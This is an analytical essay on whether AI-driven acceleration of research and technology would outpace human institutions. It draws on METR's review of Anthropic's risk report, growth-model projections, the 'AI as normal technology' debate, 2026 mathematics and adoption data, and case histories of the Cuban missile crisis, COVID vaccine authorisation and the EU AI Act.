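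Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Its public risk report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A government that relied on the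 public report would have had little reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

### How close AI is to sustaining the acceleration

A company that keeps adding people and chips can double its pace of progress without starting an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates what progress would need to keep accelerating with the number of people and chips fixed. This depends on three effects: how much better AI increases research effort, how much that effort improves algorithms, and how much better algorithms improve AI. If the product of the three is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

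To make up for the growing difficulty of research problems, each one-point gain in AI capability on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that engineers report suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. Gains of 9% would still speed up research, making it about 2.4 times as productive over ten points, but this is short of the roughly fourfold increase needed.

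The 9% estimate depends on self-reports, so it may be too high. It also averages over a period when agents improved greatly, and Cunningham and colleagues find plenty of evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary spurt. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing calculations run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Once those gains are used up, progress would depend on work that AI speeds up less, such as designing new kinds of model, where testing an idea takes much more time and compute.

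How close AI is to the threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this rate from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Outsiders have only uncertain figures for the compute used to train models released since 2024. If developers used less than outsiders assume, their algorithms have improved faster than outsiders think.

Finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Running automated researchers and testing their ideas would compete for the other 90%.

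## Projections from faster AI to faster technology and industry

Even if Anthropic has doubled its pace of AI progress, a health ministry or an army will be affected only when medicine or weapons start to change faster too. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse projected that AI systems doing research could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even without a software intelligence explosion. They thought this more likely than not unless the world agreed to slow AI down.

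### How much research a century in a decade would take

The calculation applies the growth equation to technology as a whole. It uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This gives an r of about 0.31, far below the estimates for AI software. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, the economy gets about 3.5 times as much output from the same labour and capital.

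To fit that century into ten years, progress would have to be ten times as fast. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, this takes 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Researchers would also use up the easier ideas ten times as fast, so to keep up the pace, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Ten years of 40% growth is a 29-fold increase, which on top of the initial 21.5-fold jump would bring effort to about 620 times its starting level. If effort instead grew steadily from the start, it would have to double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade.

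### How much research AI could supply

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the compute needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on overall research while AI does only a small part of it, but it matters much more after parity, when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades.

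The conservative projection covers the decade after parity. It assumes that a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing and that there is no software feedback loop. Software efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year, and the compute for running AI doubles each year. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. In the growth equation, that produces more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

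MacAskill and Moorhouse's table gives the increase in this scenario as ten-million-fold, which is consistent with their assumptions. One passage mistakenly gives it as ten-billion-fold. The error does not change their conclusion, because ten-million-fold is still far more than they need.

The conservative projection may not be very conservative. It assumes software becomes 10,000 times as efficient while training runs stay the same size, yet many past software improvements were valuable mainly because training runs were growing. If software stopped improving, growth in compute alone would give a 1,000-fold increase, which barely meets the requirement. It is also unclear why a power shortage would stop training runs from growing but allow the compute for running AI to double every year. More efficient chips and spreading the work across many sites could each explain part of the difference.

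On Forethought's website, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that larger training runs might bring smaller and smaller gains. They expect only a "significant fraction" of AI to go into research. If that fraction stayed constant, AI research effort would reach parity later but grow just as fast.

The projection could also be too low, because it treats better AI only as more researchers, not as smarter ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

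The tenfold pace would arrive some time after parity. If AI effort started level with human effort and grew fivefold a year, the two together would take nearly two years to reach 21.5 times the human level. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that research could take a few years to turn into new technology, which would delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

### Experiments and equipment

Chemists need laboratories, and drug trials need patients and time, but the calculation so far treats research as pure thought. To correct for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% in research effort and physical labour and equipment a weight of 30%, based on the share of US research spending that goes on labour. If the physical part did not grow at all, the initial jump in thinking would have to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and later growth about 57% a year instead of 40%.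 Over ten years this comes to about 7,000-fold, which they round up to 10,000-fold.

| Case | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed, with an initial jump | about 620-fold |
| Needed, with steady growth | about 1,000-fold |
| Needed, if laboratories do not expand | about 10,000-fold |
| Conservative projection for AI | about 10-million-fold |
| Aggressive projection, with a software feedback loop | about 100-trillion-fold |

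The adjustment is small because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment at 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited AI thinking could make technological progress only about 2.5 times as fast until people built more laboratories, so growth in AI alone could not produce a century's worth of progress in a decade.

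MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, in a footnote they credit to him. They model the limit by making the pace of progress depend on the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. They concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear", especially because it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would reach 13 times today's pace only at the end of the decade. If research effort grew steadily, the average would be about seven times today's pace, or about 70 years of progress in ten years.

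The main text defends the projection on the grounds that a century of progress is an average over all fields, so medicine and particle physics could stand still if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. This is true, but governments would face different decisions if that progress were mostly theorems and software than if it included new weapons and medicines.

They also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment. Once AI makes intellectual work abundant, it could be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Companies would have a strong reason to build more laboratories, and AI could direct human technicians until robots were ready. This is convincing where experiments are quick or can run side by side, but less so where they measure a slow process. A trial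 of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

AI can sometimes replace experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. They add that laboratory methods reveal details AlphaFold does not, including some that matter for how a drug works. Faster prediction therefore shortens one step in drug development but leaves later steps, including human trials, largely unchanged.

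### The industrial explosion

Faster technological progress would bring better robots, which could set off an industrial explosion. To show how fast industry might then grow, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can build copies of themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories are always building more factories, their number grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half. For comparison, new power plants and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, not counting permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

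Robots might multiply faster, because they could quickly pay for themselves. Suppose a $100,000 robot does the job of a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It can work almost around the clock, about five times the worker's hours, so it does work worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it earns back its price in less than six months.

This calculation assumes that the robot does as much per hour as a person. That was far from true in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". The calculation also assumes that the work stays as valuable when many more robots can do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the market would eventually become saturated, but until then they expect outside investors to pay for robots faster than the robots' own earnings could.

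Slow permits could hold back this growth, but governments would lose out by insisting on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if even one country waived the rules and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Other countries would then have to choose between their safeguards and keeping up.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that advances in AI will change society this quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, and they expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In a presentation of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn to use the products, for instance to make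 simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Electrifying factories took decades, partly because owners had to rearrange their buildings and production lines before electric motors brought much benefit. Self-driving cars, another of Narayanan's examples, took many years to go from working prototypes to carrying paying passengers.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. A company can offer a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion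 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the slowest parts. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs of not modernising it are well known, and inventing a better system would not remove the constraints that hold it back.

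Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system that improved its own design would still face most of the limits on its power, because those limits lie outside the system. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This estimate makes "nowhere close" harder to defend, although it does not show that AI can sustain its own improvement.

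The two sides are partly forecasting different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse's technology explosion means faster invention, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about adoption. Both could be right if laboratories invented things much faster but most businesses and hospitals took decades to use them.

Some inventions can have large effects without wide adoption. A single army can deploy a new weapon, and an AI company can use a new system in its own research as soon as training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has many chances to shape AI's effects when people deploy it. Society has fewer chances when the developer is also the user and outsiders may not know the system exists. Their argument is therefore strongest for benefits that depend on many people and institutions, such as better medical care and higher productivity, and weakest for several of the grand challenges.

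*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor published on Substack, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That may be so, but how profound a change is tells us little about how much time governments have, since one that takes 50 years leaves room to correct mistakes.

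### Mathematics in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to be among the fields that sped up most, and in 2026 it did. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than mathematicians solved between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

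In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Earlier progress was slower. Between January 2024 and August 2025, a website that tracks the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", including some that people had solved years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The two collections differ in difficulty, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

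Taken at face value, djbinder's count implies a speed-up far greater than tenfold. But AI was working through a backlog of well-known questions, and at that rate it would finish a list of 100 within about a year. Mathematics also advances through new concepts and new questions, not only through solutions to famous problems. It also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it.

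The results have yet to change other technology. Shortly after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but had no doubt that some would have practical value if mathematicians understood the new ideas in them. This fits the gap between invention and use that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But Aaronson adds that people could also let AI understand and apply the ideas for them. If they did, the gap might shrink, at least for uses that need no factory, clinical trial or change in the law.

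### Business adoption

Businesses have taken up AI much more gradually. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used it to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new wording caused that jump, so comparing figures from before and after the change doesn't show how much adoption grew.

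Under the new wording, adoption has kept rising. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) finds that adoption among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. Among firms with fewer than 100 employees, it was between 21% and 28%. Other measures are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September.

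AI use has so far had little measurable effect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Tabarrok found that in the Census Bureau's most recent survey on the question, which ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their number of employees.

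The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, whereas a century of progress in a decade would raise it by about 13% every year. The gap shows how far ordinary businesses were from such growth in the same year that AI transformed research mathematics. Officials who watch economic statistics for signs of a technology explosion could therefore miss its early stages. The executives' forecast does not refute the projection, because they were thinking about the tools they could foresee using, and the projection starts only after AI does as much research as all human researchers.

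## The argument that human decisions speed up less than technology

If AI brought a century of technological progress in a decade, governments would have only that decade to deal with the results. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935.

### The compressed century

In this version of history, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. As the European empires break up, 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months, and the Cuban missile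 crisis lasts 31 hours.

This could not have happened, because the people who made the discoveries and negotiated the treaties could not have worked ten times as fast. In the future case, AI would do the research, so technology could speed up even if the people who have to respond to it did not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a uniform acceleration would change nothing. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, and President Kennedy and his advisers had also talked, slept and changed their minds ten times as fast, they would have had as much discussion in 31 hours as they really had in 13 days. Under asymmetric acceleration, technology speeds up more than people and institutions do, so they become slower relative to it.

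Their second thought experiment isolates this effect. In it, technology advances between 1925 and 2025 as it did in reality, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. The missile crisis still lasts 13 days, but Kennedy is awake for less than 22 hours of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people would be more likely to make serious mistakes because they would have less time to understand each development and be under more pressure to act.

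Both thought experiments probably exaggerate the burden on governments, because many advances require no public decision. Ten times as many mathematical proofs, for example, would give a minister little extra to do. The burden depends on how many consequential decisions governments face each year, and that number need not rise as fast as technology advances.

### Which stages of a decision AI could shorten

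A public decision involves several kinds of work, and AI could speed up some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Scanning research, sales data and incident reports | Getting companies to disclose what they are doing |
| Understanding | Explaining the subject and answering questions | Officials learning unfamiliar ideas and checking the advice |
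| Deliberating | Drafting options and estimating their effects | People reading, arguing and changing their minds |
| Gaining consent | Collecting and summarising public opinion | Elections, consultations and building trust between rivals |
| Enacting | Writing the law and the supporting analysis | Notice periods, votes and court challenges |
| Carrying out | Writing guidance and processing applications | Hiring and training staff, building facilities |
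| Learning from results | Analysing data as they arrive | Waiting for effects to appear and admitting mistakes |

Decision-makers can take a long time to notice a change even when nobody is hiding it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots start moving goods while workers continue to pick and pack them. The workers' hours, pace and pay may change, but employment statistics record only that they still have jobs. AI could analyse better data quickly, but someone would first have to collect it.

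Liu divides the delay in governing such robots into three parts: the time until their effects become reliably visible, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the time until help reaches the people affected. A response counts as substantive only if it does something concrete, such as changing an enforceable duty, opening a formal review or releasing money, so announcing a consultation, however quickly, does not count.

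At the enacting stage, the law requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. In 2020, its advisers met to consider Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the notice rule may be why, although it could explain only about half of the wait.

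Other delays come from the work agencies must do before issuing a rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how US agencies have to prepare cost-benefit analyses and environmental assessments, and how their lawyers rewrite proposals to survive possible lawsuits. AI could produce much of this material in hours. But it could also help opponents write longer objections and bring more lawsuits, so the whole process might speed up less than the drafting.

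A legislature could shorten a notice period with a single vote, but it could not make people learn faster. A country could hold elections and consultations more often or finish them sooner, but voters would still need time to form an opinion.

Learning from results may be the hardest stage to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes. If a policy takes three years to show its effects, and technology is advancing ten times as fast as before, those three years will bring as much technological change as 30 years used to. The results may then be little help in deciding what to do next.

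### A worked example

Suppose a government takes twelve months to introduce a new safety rule, and AI then speeds up half of the work tenfold. That half now takes 0.6 months instead of six, while the other half still takes six. The whole process takes 6.6 months, so the government acts almost twice as fast.

Meanwhile, the world is changing ten times as fast, so those 6.6 months contain 66 months of change at the old pace. The rule is now five and a half years out of date when it takes effect, up from one year.

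Better AI would hardly help. Even if it did its half of the work instantly, the world would still go through 60 months' worth of change before the government finished. To bring that down to the original 12, the government would have to finish in 1.2 months, which would mean cutting the fixed six months to about 18 days.

The result depends heavily on how fast the world is changing. If it changed only twice as fast, 6.6 months would bring as much change as 13.2 months at the old pace, barely more than before AI arrived. METR estimated a speed-up of about that size for AI progress at Anthropic in 2026. A government that used AI this well to make a rule about AI models could roughly keep up if progress doubled in speed, but would fall far behind if it sped up tenfold.

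Whether a rule goes out of date also depends on what it says. Bengio and colleagues describe rules that require AI developers to manage risks more carefully if they train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more compute when it runs, so these thresholds may now miss some capable systems. A law against fraud does not go out of date in the same way, because it applies whatever technology the fraudster uses.

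### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a related problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, other technologies, investments and habits have come to depend on the technology.

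The dilemma gets worse if technology speeds up more than human decisions do. Suppose people need five years to recognise a technology's harms and it becomes entrenched after ten. They have five years in which they know about the problem and can still fix it fairly easily. If the technology becomes entrenched after one year and people still need five to recognise the harms, they learn about the problem only once it has become hard to fix.

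In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, Thierer (2018) reads the Collingridge dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies before their effects are known. Genus and Stirling show that Collingridge instead wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer those with low fixed costs, where people could discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. He worried most about projects with large units, long lead times and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations.

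By these criteria, AI is a mixed case. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its own servers, but data centres and chip factories are large, expensive and specialised. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle, because rivals race to improve the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. His advice to avoid decisions that cannot be made in small steps would be hard to follow in a race between companies or countries.

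Later scholars have found gaps in his account. Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to identify everyone a technology affects, or how to give those people real influence. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points to work that puts more emphasis on uncertainty and argues that the tension between knowledge and control involves more than timing. If so, slowing a technology down would give people more time, but they still might not learn what they needed to know.

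Legal scholars call their version of the dilemma the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while the law is, if anything, getting slower, because of deadlocked legislatures, cumbersome rulemaking and slow courts. As a result, some problems have only obsolete rules or no meaningful rules at all.

The book containing that chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), includes an example from US air pollution law. Congress tied the requirements for reducing ozone to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising the standard.

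This work shows that law could lag behind technology long before AI did any research, and that societies have lived with the lag for decades. A lag alone therefore does not prove that disaster is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse need the stronger claim that the gap would widen quickly and affect decisions that are hard to reverse.

Some scholars think it is misleading to describe law and technology as being in a race. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, complains that the claim that law cannot keep up has gone unchecked for decades. The law professor Ari Waldman told the Law and Society Association that technology companies use law to advance their own designs and profits, and he sees the claim that law lags behind partly as an excuse for minimal regulation. On this view, the speed of technology is partly a political choice, but a government's decision to change it would have to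 pass through the same slow stages as any other.

Existing institutions might also slow technology without anyone making a new decision. If a drug needs approval, a slow regulator delays the drug rather than falling behind it. Organised opposition could delay adoption further, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The same review also gives the opposing view that highly capable AI could solve its own deployment problems and that competition would push organisations to adopt it.

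### Emergencies and AI advisers

Governments can move much faster in an emergency, as they have in wars and pandemics. Suppose the government in the invented example treats its safety rule as urgent and cuts the fixed six months to one month. With AI's help, the process takes 1.6 months, during which the world goes through 16 months of change. That is only a third more change than during the process before the acceleration, so a government might come close to keeping up with a single emergency.

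A government would have more difficulty with a long series of these decisions. If they used to arise once a year and now arise ten times a year, and each takes about 1.6 months, they require 16 months of work every 12 months. Leaders who can deal with only one at a time will fall further behind each year. Emergency procedures also save time by cutting short deliberation and consent. People may accept this for a few months, but if it lasted a decade, they would in effect be living under a different form of government.

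AI could help with more than paperwork. Chan and colleagues cite research on AI helping people find common ground in democratic deliberation. More speculatively, they suggest that AI might speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. The thought experiment about waking hours also leaves out better advice, which could partly make up for lost time. A minister with 100 minutes and an excellent adviser may decide better than one with a whole day and a poor briefing.

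MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. Trust could be another bottleneck, because officials usually learn whether to rely on an adviser by seeing how earlier advice turned out. If developers replaced their models every few weeks, an adviser might be obsolete before anyone knew how good its advice had been. Officials could rely on the record of earlier models from the same developer, but only if the new ones behaved similarly.

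### Defence and delegation

Some threats can be met without a public decision, but human procedures could still slow the response. Chan and colleagues note this risk even in cybersecurity, where they think defence could keep pace with attack. AI might find a flaw and write the repair within minutes, but a hospital may still want to test the repair before changing software that its doctors depend on. Asymmetric acceleration is therefore still a problem in cybersecurity, though a smaller one than in biology.

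Governments could also hand some decisions to AI entirely. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents could represent citizens, using detailed models of what those citizens value. If a company's AI planned infrastructure that affected millions of people, these agents could negotiate limits on it in real time. The paper warns that countries relying on human decision cycles may struggle to compete. It also acknowledges that agents extrapolating from people's past preferences lack accountability and may not notice when people change their minds. It leaves open how the agents could stay legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee. People would still have to agree beforehand on what to delegate, and making that decision publicly would be slow.

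### Whether slower law is better law

Dickinson rejects the assumption that law ought to keep pace with technology. He argues that hurried laws about particular technologies can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect large companies from competitors. General laws on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm already apply to new inventions. He prefers broad standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, to precise rules, because a court can apply a standard to facts that the legislature never foresaw. He expects courts that apply standards to respond sooner than legislatures when facts change quickly.

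One of his examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote in the 1980s to combat hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered whether the Act covered a police officer who had permission to use a licence plate database but searched it for personal reasons. The government's reading of the Act could have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile in breach of a website's terms. The Court rejected that reading by six votes to three.

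The case shows how poorly a law can work once people use a technology in new ways. But it weakens Dickinson's claim about courts, since lower courts had disagreed about the question for decades before the Supreme Court settled it. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that careful drafting can solve this kind of problem. She argues that laws written to be neutral between technologies still fail as technology changes, and that the legal system needs institutions that keep adapting it.

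Dickinson's approach works best where harms are limited and similar cases recur, as with defamation or consumer fraud, because courts can compensate the victims and improve the law from one case to the next. It is much less suited to the grand challenges, because courts usually act after the damage is done, and no payment could reverse the release of an engineered virus or the seizure of a government.

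In the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considers a compromise in which lawmakers largely leave a technology alone until it is nearly ready for use. He sees two drawbacks. Lawmakers would have to learn about the technology in a hurry while companies waited to introduce it, and by then its design might be too closely tied to other systems to change. Faster progress would make both problems worse by shortening the time between the first research and widespread use.

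## Case histories of how long institutions took to act

The five cases below range from a thirteen-day military crisis to a European law whose last duties will take effect more than seven years after it was proposed. In each case, AI could have sped up some of the work, but much of the time was spent persuading people or waiting for evidence or a date fixed in advance.

### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

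On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy heard about them on the morning of 16 October. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

For the first six days of the Cuban missile crisis the public knew nothing, so Kennedy's advisers could argue in private. On the first day they talked mostly about air strikes, possibly followed by an invasion. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a naval blockade that evening, but most of the others took several more days to agree. A blockade would keep out further weapons and give Khrushchev time to back down. On 21 October an air force general told Kennedy that even a large air strike might miss some of the missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade the next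 evening.

On 16 October Kennedy could not have accepted the terms that eventually ended the crisis, because Khrushchev had not yet proposed them. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first offer openly and agreed to the Turkish demand in secret.

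MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, who wrote that if the government had had to decide in 24 hours, its course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". Air strikes were still the leading option after one day, which supports his view. Washington also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Kennedy was only one participant, judging something that never happened. But recordings of the first day's meetings show that he raised the possibility of an invasion himself, so he was among those who had time to reconsider.

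More time also brought new dangers. While the advisers talked, Soviet crews kept preparing the missiles for launch. On 27 October, the twelfth day, Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba. The same day, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo. A fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, is credited with talking him out of it. A shorter crisis might have avoided both incidents.

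AI could have saved about a day in analyzing the photographs. It could also have helped with Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which took roughly half a day to reach Washington because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate it and cable it in sections. The longest delay came before the thirteen days began. For more than five weeks, no American spy plane had flown over western Cuba, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials feared a diplomatic incident. Better image analysis would not have shortened that delay, because there were no images to analyze. The advisers also did not need AI to think of the blockade. McNamara had suggested it on the first evening, and they spent the week deciding whether it was the right choice.

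### Authorising a COVID vaccine, 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine eleven months later, on 11 December. The previous fastest vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

Testing took most of the eleven months. Human trials began in April. The main trial, with about 44,000 volunteers, started on 27 July, and the companies announced its final results on 18 November. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught COVID to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The final analysis used 170 cases. AI might have shortened the wait a little by predicting where infections would rise, so the companies could recruit more volunteers there. It could have saved little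 time on design, because BioNTech had its first candidates within weeks of seeing the sequence.

The 15-day notice rule accounts for only part of the month between Pfizer and BioNTech's first results, on 9 November, and the meeting of the FDA's advisers on 10 December. The FDA had asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the second dose. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November, once they had those data, and the FDA scheduled the meeting for 20 days later. Its staff spent those weeks checking the results.

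Even if AI had checked the data in a day, the FDA would have had to wait for the notice period to end. It could have avoided the wait by announcing a provisional date before the application arrived, since everyone knew it was coming.

Britain's regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA did. It had been reviewing the data in stages since October and did not hold a public meeting. The FDA's slower process included one, where outsiders could question the evidence for a vaccine that many Americans distrusted. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID at the time, although the first doses were too scarce to have prevented most of those deaths.

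The FDA could move this fast only because Congress had created the emergency procedure in 2004. Full approval of the same vaccine took until August 2021.

### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has taken much longer.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | 20 |
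| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk systems begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 87 |

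The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the national governments settled their position on the proposal. Negotiators then had to add rules for these models to a law designed mainly for specific uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

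Reaching a political deal took 32 of the 39 months before the law entered into force. Legal checks, translation into the EU's 24 official languages and formal votes took up most of the remaining seven. AI could have done much of the checking and translation. If that had cut the seven months to one, the law would have entered into force after 33 months instead of 39.

The later delays were mostly deliberate. Lawmakers gave companies a year to prepare for the duties on general-purpose models, and made the Commission wait another year before enforcing them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or education, were due to begin the same day, but lawmakers postponed them, and the Commission now gives December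 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates. They did so partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. AI can draft a standard quickly, but the companies and national bodies on the drafting committees still have to agree on it.

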